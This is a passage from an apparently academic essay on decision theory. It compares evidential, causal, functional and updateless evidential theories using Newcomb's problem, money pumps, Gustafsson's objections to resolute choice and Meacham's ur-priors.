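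The main argument on the other side appeals to a principle that the philosopher William MacAskill named Guaranteed Payoffs in 2019, which says that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the one that brings most. An agent in front of two full boxes knows this, yet takes $1,000 less than it could. Schwarz agrees that it should take both. He accepts that a designer might want to give an agent a disposition to leave the money, but he thinks this doesn't settle what the agent should do with the boxes in front of it. Ahmed's position leads to the same verdict, since he thinks an act can be rational before some information arrives and irrational afterwards.

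One-boxers should find this objection harder to use than two-boxers do, because someone who takes only the opaque box has already decided not to do what full information would favour. But the agent with transparent boxes has that information when choosing, unlike the one-boxer.

The e-mail case also differs from the transparent boxes in that, once the message is there, refusing the researcher leaves the investor $100 million better off than paying him, whether or not there is a scandal, whereas leaving the $1,000 makes the agent poorer, given what the boxes contain. An agent can therefore consistently refuse the researcher and take both transparent boxes, as agents who follow CDT or insist on ratifiability would do. But those agents also take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Of the theories in the table, only FDT and updateless EDT combine one-boxing there with refusing the researcher,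 and both require the agent to leave the $1,000.

### Resolute choice

Money-pump arguments that rely on foresight assume decision-tree separability, Gustafsson's term for the principle that whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what can still be reached from that point. The job candidate uses this assumption when she ignores the offers she has already refused and predicts that she will swap A for C at the last offer. So does the investor when it predicts that it will pay and therefore buys the spam filter.

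Resolute choice is the main alternative. A resolute agent sticks to a plan it has adopted, even if it would choose differently without the plan. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how this might work and rejects them all.

| Account | What happens once the agent adopts a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan although it prefers not to | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
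| Revision | Its preferences change to favour the plan | It escapes by giving up the preferences he is criticizing |
| Constraint | It can no longer depart from the plan | The original problem offered no such option |
| Second-order | It gains a higher-level preference for steadfastness | This belongs among its ordinary preferences, if it cares about it |
| Fine-grained | It cares about keeping to the plan, or about not being exploited | Past plans and lost opportunities give it no reason to act now |
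| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers to depart from it | If it has no preference for the plan, departing is not irrational |

The conservative account could not help the investor, because the investor definitely prefers to pay once it has read the e-mail. Under the revision account, the investor could refuse to pay, but only by ceasing to rank the two acts as EDT does. This would support the critics because, as Gustafsson says, a change of preferences that defeats a money pump is a victory for the money-pump argument.

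A follower of Meacham's rule doesn't fit neatly into any row, since it may never have adopted a plan. The counter-preferential account comes closest if the agent's preferences are simply the news values it assigns after reading the e-mail. But the agent can deny that those are its preferences and say that it prefers whichever act belongs to the best policy.

Gustafsson also argues that, even if adopting a plan was a good means to an agent's ends, following it no longer serves those ends once the agent prefers to depart from it. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post responding to his book, replies that updateless agents reject separability. They choose partly for the sake of what happens in other branches of the tree, including ones they can no longer reach. For the investor, those are the branches in which there is no scandal and the researcher never writes, because the investor would refuse.

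The post adds that Gustafsson's arguments against resoluteness depend on separability. This is only partly fair, because he sets separability aside when he discusses resolute choice and gives separate objections to each account. But his claim that the plan has stopped serving the agent's ends seems to assume that only outcomes the agent can still reach matter. An updateless agent would deny that, so the argument is unlikely to persuade it.

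However, rejecting separability also lets other agents avoid money pumps. The candidate with cyclic preferences could adopt a policy of refusing every offer and keep contract A without paying. The ambiguity-averse agent could keep its ticket in the same way. So someone who defends EDT by rejecting separability can no longer use pumps that rely on backward induction to criticize other people's preferences.

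### Which starting credences to use

An agent that evaluates policies from before the information arrived has to decide how far back to go. Meacham considers using the first credences the agent ever had, but finds this arbitrary. He prefers what he calls ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. He also mentions using the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

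The choice makes little difference in the e-mail case. If q is the starting credence in a scandal, paying costs the investor on average (1 − q) × $100 million more than refusing. Refusing is therefore better for every q below 1, as long as the policy itself is not evidence of a scandal.

The choice between an agent's first credences and its ur-priors matters more in Newcomb's problem. Meacham imagines an agent whose first credences already include the contents of the boxes. An agent using those credences would take both boxes, because no policy would be evidence about the contents. If it used ur-priors instead, it would ignore what it had known from the start and take one box.

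Mathematical knowledge raises a similar problem. In one version of counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor asks the agent for $1,000 if a certain digit of pi is odd. If the digit is even, the predictor gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. The digit turns out to be odd, and the predictor asks for the money. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 when evaluated without knowing the digit, but −$1,000 when evaluated with knowledge of all of mathematics. An updateless agent therefore needs to settle which mathematical truths to set aside before it can decide whether to pay.

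The agent may also never have had the right credences. An investor that learns of the researcher's scheme from the e-mail learns at the same time that the e-mail has arrived. To evaluate its policy, it has to construct the credences it would have if it knew about the scheme but not that the e-mail had arrived.

Meacham also sketches a rule that coordinates different agents by choosing one strategy for every possible agent and evaluating it with shared ur-priors. This could help in Conitzer's version with two women, White and Black. Both would refuse the second bet, because accepting it loses money on average when the strategy is evaluated from the point before either of them wakes.

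### Whether a repaired theory is still evidential

Updateless EDT keeps Jeffrey's formula, which applies to the proposition "I follow this policy" as well as to single acts. An agent that picks the policy with the highest news value is therefore still recognizably following Jeffrey's theory.

But the investor that refuses after reading the e-mail does the opposite of what EDT, as Ahmed summarizes it, recommends. At that point, learning that it will refuse is worse news, by $50 million, than learning that it won't. It refuses because, before the e-mail, it would have been glad to learn that it was the kind of agent that refuses. Ahmed and Price defend EDT by appealing to the evidence an agent has when it chooses, and an updateless agent deliberately ignores some of that evidence when it compares policies. Ahmed and Price could reasonably say that such an agent follows a different theory.

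Lewis attacked evidential decision theory for managing the news, and he would probably have recognized the same fault in the repaired theory. Jeffrey's smoker still manages the news. He gives up a cigarette that he would enjoy whether or not he has the gene, because quitting is a sign that he doesn't have it. He accepts this loss both before and after he chooses, so nobody can charge him to prevent a change of mind.
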